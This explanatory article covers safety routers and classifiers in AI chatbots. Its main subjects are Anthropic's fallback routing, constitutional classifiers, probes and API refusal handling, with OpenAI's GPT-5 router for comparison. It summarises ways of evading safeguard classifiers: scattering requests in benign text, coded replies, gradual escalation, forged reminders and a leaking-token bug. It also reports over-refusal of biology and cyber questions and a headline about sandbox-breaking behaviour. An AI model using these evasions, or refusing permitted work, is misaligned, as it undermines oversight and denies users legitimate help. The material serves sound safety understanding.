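# Safety routers in AI chatbots: how they replace responses, who must use them and what exposed system prompts show

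## What is a safety router?

A safety router is the part of a chat service that determines whether the model a user selected will answer a message. It acts on the output of a safety classifier, a smaller model that scores text for a defined kind of risk, such as help with a cyberattack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such layers around their chat models. Both companies also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but the router is separate from that training.

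Suppose a system administrator has picked Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, and asks it to run a penetration test on her company's web server, which means attacking the server with the owner's permission and reporting any weaknesses it finds. Her request is a small part of what the model will read. The service first places a system prompt ahead of it, which is text from the provider or a developer that instructs the model. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps in *System Prompts*. They supply information such as the current date and encourage habits such as putting code in a standard format. The earlier turns of the conversation follow the system prompt, along with any files, search results or stored memories that the service has attached.

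Classifiers then score the request. They cover everything the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so a passage in an attached file can trigger one even if the user typed nothing of the kind. A classifier flags the request when it places the text in a restricted category. Anthropic lists penetration testing among the requests its cyber classifiers may flag. If they flag the administrator's request, the service re-runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic calls this fallback, and Opus 4.8 is the fallback model. The administrator sees a notice that the model has switched, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it.

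If no classifier fires, Opus 5 starts writing, and the checking continues. Chat services display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can end the answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial answer when this happens. A fallback doesn't guarantee a reply either, since Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may block the request too.

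A refusal is a response that declines the request. The chat model may refuse because of its training or its system prompt. For instance, the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 instructs the model not to write malware, even for someone who seems to have a good reason. A classifier may also stop the request before the chat model produces any text. In both cases, developers who connect to Claude through its programming interface (the API) get a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* points them to a separate field that names the classifier responsible, but someone who sees only the text of a refusal can't check that field.

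### What can happen after a flag

Fallback is the best-documented outcome of a flag, but there are others:

- The service declines the request. If a user asks Opus 5 to repeat its internal reasoning word for word, Anthropic blocks the request and no other model takes it up.
- Another model answers. A virology request that could serve a researcher or an attacker goes from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.
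- The service injects an instruction. Anthropic lists a "cyber_warning" among the reminders it may add to a conversation with Opus 4.7.
- The same model answers, with its behaviour altered. Claude Fable 5, at its launch in June 2026, was designed to give weaker help to people building rival language models.
- The conversation pauses. A Claude user who has turned off automatic switching must edit the flagged message or send it to a weaker model by hand.

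Fable 5's system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, described three ways to alter the model's behaviour, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model through a small set of extra or changed weights. Fable 5 would still write the reply, and the user would not be notified. Anthropic has since revised the card, and that safeguard now triggers a visible fallback to an Opus model. The original design still shows that a provider can technically alter a model's behaviour without changing the model name on the reply.

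Users can forge injected reminders, because reminders arrive in the same stream of text as the user's own words. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns the model that users may add text in tags claiming to come from Anthropic, and states that genuine reminders never loosen the model's restrictions. Forging a reminder doesn't work against fallback, because the switch to another model doesn't depend on the first model accepting any text as genuine.

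### Safety routing and cost routing

Most research on routers has nothing to do with safety. Its subject is money, or more exactly how to avoid paying for a large model when a small one would do. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give the rule in compact form. For each available model, the router estimates Q, the quality of the answer that model would write, and C, the cost of producing it. It then picks the model with the highest value of

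(1 − λ)Q − λC

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only quality counts, and at λ = 1 the cheapest model always wins. Nothing in the expression stands for harm.

A safety router instead moves a request away from the selected model whenever a classifier flags the message, however good or cheap that model's answer would have been. A router designed to get the best answer would send a difficult virology problem to the strongest model available, but Anthropic's router can send it to a weaker model because the strongest one would answer it well.

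The public learned about routers through the kind that balances cost and quality. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. Many people took it for a single model. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". It also kept learning from use, including from when users switched models themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the router was meant to make it unnecessary.

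GPT-5's router failed almost at once. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on August 8, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes complaints that went beyond this outage. Users resented losing control over which model they got. Some mourned older models that they had treated as friends or therapists, and some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes split one query between models and so produced answers that subtly contradicted themselves, though he could not confirm this.

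OpenAI made concessions over the following months. Altman promised to make clearer which model was answering, and OpenAI gave paying users the older GPT-4o back. It then added manual settings to ChatGPT, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described as a shift away from automatic routing. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. By the time of GPT-5.5 in 2026, users could turn automatic switching on or off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

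On September 2, 2025, less than a month after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI announced a second use for the same router. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that OpenAI would soon send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". A safety router therefore overrides a choice the user has already made, unlike a cost router, which chooses on the user's behalf. OpenAI eventually let users make that second choice themselves again.

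Claude users can also turn off automatic switching, but this doesn't make the selected model answer. The chat pauses instead of switching to another model.

The override need not lead to a weaker model. Anthropic's fallbacks switch to a less capable model that could do less damage, while OpenAI's distress routing was meant to switch to more capable models that, in OpenAI's own testing, apply safety guidelines more consistently. A change of model also doesn't prove that a safety router has acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are switched to GPT-5.6, regardless of what they were discussing.

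### Why the safeguard sits outside the model

One argument for adding a safety router to a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests is that the provider can change the router without changing the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones. By August 7, 2026, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to flag and allow, and retrained the classifier on new examples drawn from those rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes changes only to the classifier and reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

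The broad first version also had a commercial benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that it allowed the company to release Fable 5 sooner, by weeks or months, than a precise version would have. The burden fell on people with legitimate biology questions.

Another argument for a separate classifier is that the model's own judgement can fail. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and a model misled by a false story about why someone needs an exploit may struggle to notice its mistake. The classifier gives the provider another chance to catch the request. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that an outside partner tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks on Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours also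 found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

The seller chose to publish these results. The partner's test also appears to cover the whole product, with the trained model and classifiers working together. If so, it can't show how much of the resistance came from the classifiers. The case for a second check depends only on the two systems sometimes failing on different requests, which is plausible if they were trained separately but far from guaranteed when both read the same deceptive text.

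The outer layer also lets one model serve people with different permissions. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic gave them different names because their safeguards differ. The public got Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Arrangements like these are known as trusted access. If every restriction were trained into the model, a provider would have to maintain a separately trained model for each group of users. With the restrictions in a separate layer, it can switch them on or off by account.

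A drawback of safety routers is that users may not get the model they selected and may be paying for. Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions with any fallback at under 5% at launch, but the rate can be much higher for people who work in restricted fields. The first outsiders to test the model encountered frequent refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions posed by the testing company Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, included the fallback answers, so its published score for Fable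 5 partly measured Opus 4.8.

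## How does a classifier decide that a message needs different handling?

A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to a restricted category. The provider picks a threshold, and the service flags any text that scores above it. The hard parts are describing the category precisely enough for a model to learn it, and choosing a threshold that catches dangerous requests without blocking too many ordinary ones.

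*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design from which Anthropic developed its current classifiers. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The process starts with a classifier constitution. The one that Sharma and colleagues published on chemical weapons has a restricted half and a permitted half. The restricted half covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with ways around export controls. The permitted half includes high-school chemistry, how batteries work and the chemistry of perfume. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam. This classifier should let those through, and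 other safeguards have to catch them.

The team then used a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to answer without regard to harm, to write training questions across the constitution's categories, together with harmful and harmless replies. Another model filtered out any refusals. The team made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, and added harmless text collected from contractors. Finally, they fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further on the labelled examples for this one task.

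Because the rules are in plain language, a provider can revise the classifier by editing them and retraining it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. The rules for what is permitted need as much care as the rules for what is restricted. One of the main changes Sharma and colleagues made to reduce false positives in their first version was a much longer list of harmless topics.

### Setting the threshold

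With a lower threshold, a classifier catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. For instance, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For single messages from WildChat, the limit was 5%.

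These limits are choices about how much inconvenience to accept. Without them, the first prototype, which the team tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

Fable 5 was similarly cautious at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch, though Fable 5 later answered it normally. An error like this could come from a low threshold or from rules that define the category too broadly, and a user cannot tell which.

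### Checking the prompt and the reply

The 2025 design uses an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the reply as the chat model produces it. Sharma and colleagues measured what each one added by replaying a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model with only its own safety training. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

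The output classifier checks a reply while the chatbot is still generating it. At each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply once the estimate crosses the threshold. Training uses one label for the whole reply and penalizes the classifier at every token where its estimate is far from that label.

The service can't take back words that the user has already seen, so a correct flag may come too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues cut off replies to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. Of about 10,000 replies, 117 (roughly 1.2%) already contained harmful information. The surrounding software can also fail. During testing, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which for a while looked like a universal jailbreak.

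### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

The team tested their prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. They invited 405 participants, of whom an estimated 183 took an active part. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten questions. The most successful ones mostly exploited the automated grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points for their length.

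The ten-question target reflects the team's view that a person without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon, so occasional leaks matter less than a method that works every time. In a simple calculation for a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues found that even an attacker as good as their best participant was about 100,000 times less likely to finish than someone with an unguarded AI model. The calculation treats every step as independent and ignores the chance to recover from a mistake by asking again, so the number is only an illustration.

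The prototype that withstood the human attackers also refused 44% of traffic. The team then built a practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The practical version is much better suited to a commercial product, but these tests don't show that it would have withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

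### The 2026 design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses that further testing had found in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer, benign text, where the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to reply in disguised terms, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply.

The team, also at Anthropic, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for the code. The disguises also made the model's answers less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two attacks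 suggested that attackers could find disguises that lower performance less.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair because a larger model had to read every reply. To reduce this, the team used a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation runs on everything and a more demanding one runs only on what the first flags as suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, in which a simple first layer quickly discarded most of the regions that contained nothing of interest.

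In a cascade, the lightweight first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The team's first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage and used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements.

The final version uses an even cheaper first stage called a linear probe. As a chat model writes, it computes large sets of numbers, known as activations, that represent the text internally. The probe reads these numbers instead of processing the text again. At each token, it calculates

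p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. This takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

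A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Another problem was that two conversations can begin identically and only one turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring their shared opening at 50%, even though nothing harmful had happened yet. The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

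When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them worked better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Their scores matched each other less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers did. This is some evidence that one layer of checks can catch errors that another misses, although the test combined two classifiers rather than a classifier and the chat model's own judgement.

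Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
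| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older pair of classifiers.

In the table, which uses the same measure throughout, refusals fell by about a third from the older pair to the final system. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two designs before it. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but that larger drop mixes two measures. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals across sampled conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused during a month-long trial on real traffic. None of these numbers is a false-positive rate, since some of the refused queries may have been dangerous.

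The evidence on security is weaker. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. A second would have doubled its rate and put it above the exchange classifier's. The payments and questions also changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The three newer systems' improvement over the older pair, which had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, looks better supported than their ranking against each other.

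### Deciding when to use the larger classifier

Anthropic's cascade escalates exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious. If the probe confidently scores a dangerous exchange as harmless, the second classifier never checks it. An alternative is to predict when the small classifier is wrong. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a router that chooses which of two guard models, trained to classify harmful text, classifies a message. The router does not choose which chat model answers.

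The team's small guard model was Llama Guard 3 1B, and their main large one was Llama Guard 3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. They ran both on examples with known answers and gave each example the label 1 if only the large model got it right, and 0 otherwise. One example labelled 1 was a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the small model took for a real request. The router learned to predict these labels from the small model's internal representation of the text. If the router's score passes a threshold, the large model makes the decision.

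Lee and colleagues point out that the small model's uncertainty doesn't show whether the large model would do any better. The alternative of calling the large model whenever the small one is unsure therefore often adds a call that doesn't change the result.

They also calculated how well a perfect router would perform. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful examples caught, and has a maximum of 1. On one test set, the small model scored 0.67 and the large model 0.71. A perfect router would score 0.81 while using the large model on 5% of examples. It would beat the large model because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

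The actual router falls well short of this. Its F1 score for identifying the examples that needed the large model averaged 0.50 across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for the rule based on uncertainty, though that rule did better on one of the six. Even so, the overall system was about as accurate as the large model alone and added less delay than the other routing methods. A router that also used the large model's internal representation was more accurate, but it took longer than running the large model on everything.

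### Replacing the model or steering it

Once a classifier flags a message, the service can hand it to another model, as Anthropic does with fallback, or keep the same model and steer its answer. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering method that leaves the chat model's weights unchanged. A small router uses the activations from the model's final layer to estimate the probability that the message is safe. If the probability is above 0.95, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the system attaches learned safety prompts to the message before the model answers.

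These prompts are lists of numbers rather than sentences, in the same format that the model uses for words. Training adjusts them until they produce safer answers. One prompt is the same for every risky message. The other is a blend of four, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence, and the router sets the proportions. A request to steal a customer's bank details and move the money would draw on several of the four.

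Chen and colleagues found that they needed both the shared prompt and the blended prompts. On the open model Mistral-7B, the shared prompt alone made 91.5% of replies safe, but it produced unhelpful refusals and scored 5.3 for helpfulness. The blended prompts alone scored 7.4, but only 71% of replies were safe.

With the full HiRoute system, the share of safe replies to harmful requests and jailbreaks rose from 53.2% to 93.2% on Mistral-7B, from 40.2% to 94.8% on Zephyr-7B, and from 91.8% to 97.7% on Vicuna-7B. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous also rose, from 1.2% to 2.5% on Mistral-7B and from 3% to 7% on Zephyr-7B. A competing method that uses one fixed defensive prompt refused 40.5% of such requests on Mistral-7B. HiRoute also lowered Mistral-7B's score on school maths problems from 51% to 48%.

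In a separate validation test on Mistral-7B, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased safe replies to jailbreak prompts from 82% to 95%, because more messages received the safety prompts. But accuracy on maths problems fell from 50.5% to 48%.

All three models have only about 7 billion parameters and are much weaker than those behind commercial chatbots. The tests used mostly single text messages. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged which replies were safe, and people checked a sample. Chen and colleagues compared HiRoute only with other ways of steering a model, so their results don't show whether steering is safer than switching.

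With steering, the user keeps the selected model and may get a useful answer about the risks or a lawful alternative. But the selected model still writes the reply, and steering doesn't always make it safe. On Mistral-7B, about 7% of the replies to harmful requests were still unsafe. Such a failure would be more serious with a model that can explain how to carry out a cyberattack. A weaker fallback model would reveal less dangerous information if it failed. This advantage probably matters more for weapons and hacking than for a conversation about distress, where safety depends largely on the quality of the answer.

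### Why context matters

A question about how a particular lock works is ordinary on its own, but it can look suspicious after several messages about when a neighbour will be on holiday. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 test took advantage of this by starting with innocent messages and escalating gradually, or by breaking a harmful task into parts that each looked harmless. A classifier that scores each message separately can miss both tactics.

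Giving the classifier the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. Xue and colleagues studied the same difficulty in routers that balance quality against cost. If someone has been discussing COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?", a router that reads only the last message will miss the connection to illness. A router that reads everything can also fail, for example when a long block of code obscures a short question on another subject. Searching for related earlier messages isn't reliable either, because the question about food shares few words with the discussion of symptoms. Xue and colleagues' router learns how much of the history to use for each message. They didn't test it on safety, but a safety classifier also has to find the relevant part of a long conversation.

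Most of the text a classifier reads may be context rather than the user's latest message. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai to estimate costs. The average input was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average reply was about 600. Few people type that much, so most of the input was presumably earlier messages, attached files and instructions. Any of these can trigger a flag, as can a stored memory or a search result.

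The check on the reply needs context too. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system for small language models that retrieves documents before answering, then checks whether they support the answer. When they withheld the documents from the final check and changed nothing else in it, its accuracy in deciding which answers to release fell from 96% to 69.5%. Their system handled single messages and checked for unsupported claims rather than help with weapons, but the exchange classifier is based on the same idea, that a reply can be impossible to judge without the material that produced it.

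## What happens after Claude's classifiers flag a request?

The outcome depends on which model the user picked, which category the classifier flagged, and whether the request came through an Anthropic app or the API. The apps switch to another model automatically, while the API returns a refusal unless the developer has asked for a retry in advance. Anthropic introduced this system with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has since changed the fallback models and the charges.

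### Which model takes over

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, listed three restricted areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarized reasoning. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in all three areas, according to the launch text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The restriction on helping to build rival language models was initially hidden and later became a visible fallback.

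Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 later in June. Before restoring it on July 1, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier to block a reported way around the first one. On July 24 it released Opus 5 and gave developers a setting that chooses the fallback model by category, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record. By October 2026, flagged requests went to these models:

| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building advanced language models | Extracting private reasoning |
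|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, also uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

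The targets differ because Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries in biology. It therefore gives Opus 5 roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 can take over Fable's biology questions. For cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own classifiers, which send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. If Fable's cyber requests went to Opus 5 first, many would probably end up at Opus 4.8 anyway.

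### In the Claude apps

Suppose a toxicologist asks Fable 5.1 on the Claude website how an experimental drug damages liver cells, and the biology classifier flags this. Claude re-runs her question on Opus 5 in the same conversation, with the usual notice and label. The model picker, the menu where she chose Fable, switches to Opus and stays there for the rest of the conversation.

She can switch back to Fable at any time, but her original question is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the same safeguards may cause another fallback and suggests editing the earlier message before trying again.

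If Opus blocks the question too, she can reword it. Her organisation can also apply to one of Anthropic's verification programmes if it does legitimate life-sciences research.

The same switching happens in Anthropic's mobile and desktop apps and in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code can divide a job among several agents. Bricken and colleagues explain that if a classifier flags one agent's request, only that agent moves to the fallback model. One finished piece of work can therefore come from two models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that at launch, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so people testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus.

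Users can turn off automatic switching with the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default from the first time someone selects the model. When the setting is off, a flag pauses the conversation and the block still applies.

Pausing makes sense for someone who would rather reword a question than have a weaker model continue the work. It is less convenient for a long task left running unattended, because the task stops until the user returns.

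### Through the API

If the toxicologist's employer sends the same question through the API, no other model answers it by default. The developer gets a response with the stop reason "refusal" and HTTP status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. If the classifier acted before Fable wrote anything, the response's content is empty.

Developers can easily overlook refusals. A refused request doesn't technically fail, so software that monitors for failed requests won't detect it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals separately and comparing them with the number of answers from fallback models. A gap between the two would show that some part of the application isn't retrying refused requests.

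The refusal also includes a short explanation and a category. There are five named categories:

- "cyber" covers work such as developing malware or exploits.
- "bio" covers work such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with developing competing AI models.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning.
- "general_harms" covers other parts of Anthropic's usage policy.

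The category can also be empty if none of these fits. A category shows which type of rule led to the block, but not whether the request was dangerous. Anthropic warns that harmless security, life-sciences and machine-learning work can trigger the corresponding classifiers.

Developers can have the API retry refused requests by adding a "fallbacks" setting to each request. If they set it to "default", the API uses the model that Anthropic recommends for the category. They can instead name up to three permitted models for the API to try in order. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists two permitted models for Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Developers can also handle the retry in their own software, which is the only option for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

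No setting turns on fallback for a whole account, so a developer can accidentally leave it out of requests sent by a "try again" button or an agent. The user then gets a refusal where the rest of the application would have produced an answer. The API falls back only when a classifier blocks the request. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly, so whether a question gets an answer may depend on how busy the fallback model is.

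When a retry works, the response identifies the model that wrote the answer and includes a marker showing which model declined, which one took over and the category of the flag. A separate list records every attempt and the tokens it used. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 read 535 tokens and wrote none, then Opus 4.8 read 412 and wrote 264. The main token count covers only the Opus attempt, so a developer has to check the list to see both. If every model declines, the developer gets the last model's refusal, along with the list of attempts.

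### Requests with no fallback

The "default" setting doesn't guarantee a second attempt, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for some refusals. The clearest case is "reasoning_extraction".

Claude models can reason in private notes before they answer. Fable never returns the raw notes through the API, though developers can ask for a summary. Anthropic restricts access because a competitor could use the notes to train another model, a practice called distillation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

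Opus 4.8 answered these requests at Fable's launch. Anthropic now blocks them outright on Opus 5 and 5.5. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists distillation among the requests that can fall back, but its API documentation recommends no fallback for the category. Blocking is easier to justify. A weaker model is safer for hacking questions because it can give less help, but a request to copy out private reasoning would still expose the weaker model's reasoning.

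Many prompts that trigger this classifier have nothing to do with copying a model. Developers often tell a model to fill in a scratchpad before answering or to include a "reasoning" field in structured output, and Anthropic lists both as common causes of a refusal. The instruction may be in a system prompt or tool description that the user never sees. In that case, rewording the question won't help, and the developer has to change the instruction.

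Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer, give the evidence for it or summarise what it did. They can also ask conversational questions such as "why did you do that?"

For other categories, developers can't look up the default fallback for each model through the API. They have to check which model answered.

### Flags before and during an answer

A classifier can flag a request before Fable writes anything or partway through its answer. If it flags the request before Fable writes anything, the fallback model writes the whole answer. The user may notice a longer wait, because the API has to run the declined attempt before the fallback model can start.

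The effect of a flag partway through an answer depends on whether the application streams the answer, meaning that it displays the text as the model writes it. If it does, the text already on the screen stays there, the API inserts a marker, and the fallback model continues from where Fable stopped. The fallback model receives the text of the unfinished answer, but not Fable's private reasoning or any tool request Fable had started.

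The resulting answer comes from two models. The API gives Fable's name at the start of the stream, so a developer who records only that name will credit Fable with the whole answer. The marker and the list of attempts show where Opus took over.

Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished answer, and the fallback model starts again without seeing it. The response looks much as it would if the request had been flagged before Fable wrote anything, but the list of attempts still shows the tokens Fable wrote, and the developer pays for them.

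Continuing a partial answer avoids a sudden break for the reader, but it may reduce safety. Sharma and colleagues' tests showed that a flag can come too late to keep harmful information out of a reply. If that happened during a streamed answer, the fallback model would receive the harmful text as the beginning of its own reply. Opus might refuse to continue, but it would be starting from information it might not have produced itself.

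The classifier may stop a model after it has already searched the web or run code. At launch, Anthropic returned a refusal in this situation instead of trying the next model. Developers who handle the retry themselves can have the fallback model continue the unfinished response, so they don't run and pay for the same searches twice.

### Why later messages stay on the fallback model

After a fallback, the API sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It lasts for about an hour and applies only to requests that have fallback turned on.

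This is because the flagged request stays in the conversation history. If the toxicologist's next message asks for a list of references, Fable's classifiers would check her earlier question again and probably block the new message too. Sending the message directly to Opus 5 avoids an attempt that is likely to fail. The disadvantage is that Opus also answers follow-up questions that Fable could have handled safely in a new conversation.

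To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short code computed from the text so far. It doesn't store the messages for this purpose. Changing an earlier message would change the hash, so the API would presumably try Fable again. This fits with Anthropic's advice that app users edit the flagged message.

Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, and Anthropic tells developers that the API may try the original model again at any point. After the hour ends, an old question can therefore trigger a new flag even if the latest message is harmless. In the apps, by contrast, the model picker stays on Opus until the user changes it or starts another conversation.

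Under sticky routing, Fable never receives the later messages, so it doesn't decline them and the responses contain no marker for a switch. A developer who counts only markers will therefore undercount the answers from Opus. The list of attempts is more reliable because it shows that a fallback model ran and that Fable didn't. Sticky routing originally applied only to answers that weren't streamed, but it now covers streamed answers too.

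### Who pays for a flagged request

When Fable 5 launched, a refusal was free if the classifier acted before the model wrote anything. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic started charging for some of these refusals again. The rules are now:

- Anthropic charges for refusals in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, at the normal rate of the model that ran the request.
- It doesn't charge for refusals in the "cyber" or "general_harms" categories, or for those without a category, if they arrive before any output.
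- It charges for any refusal partway through an answer, including the input and whatever the model had already written.
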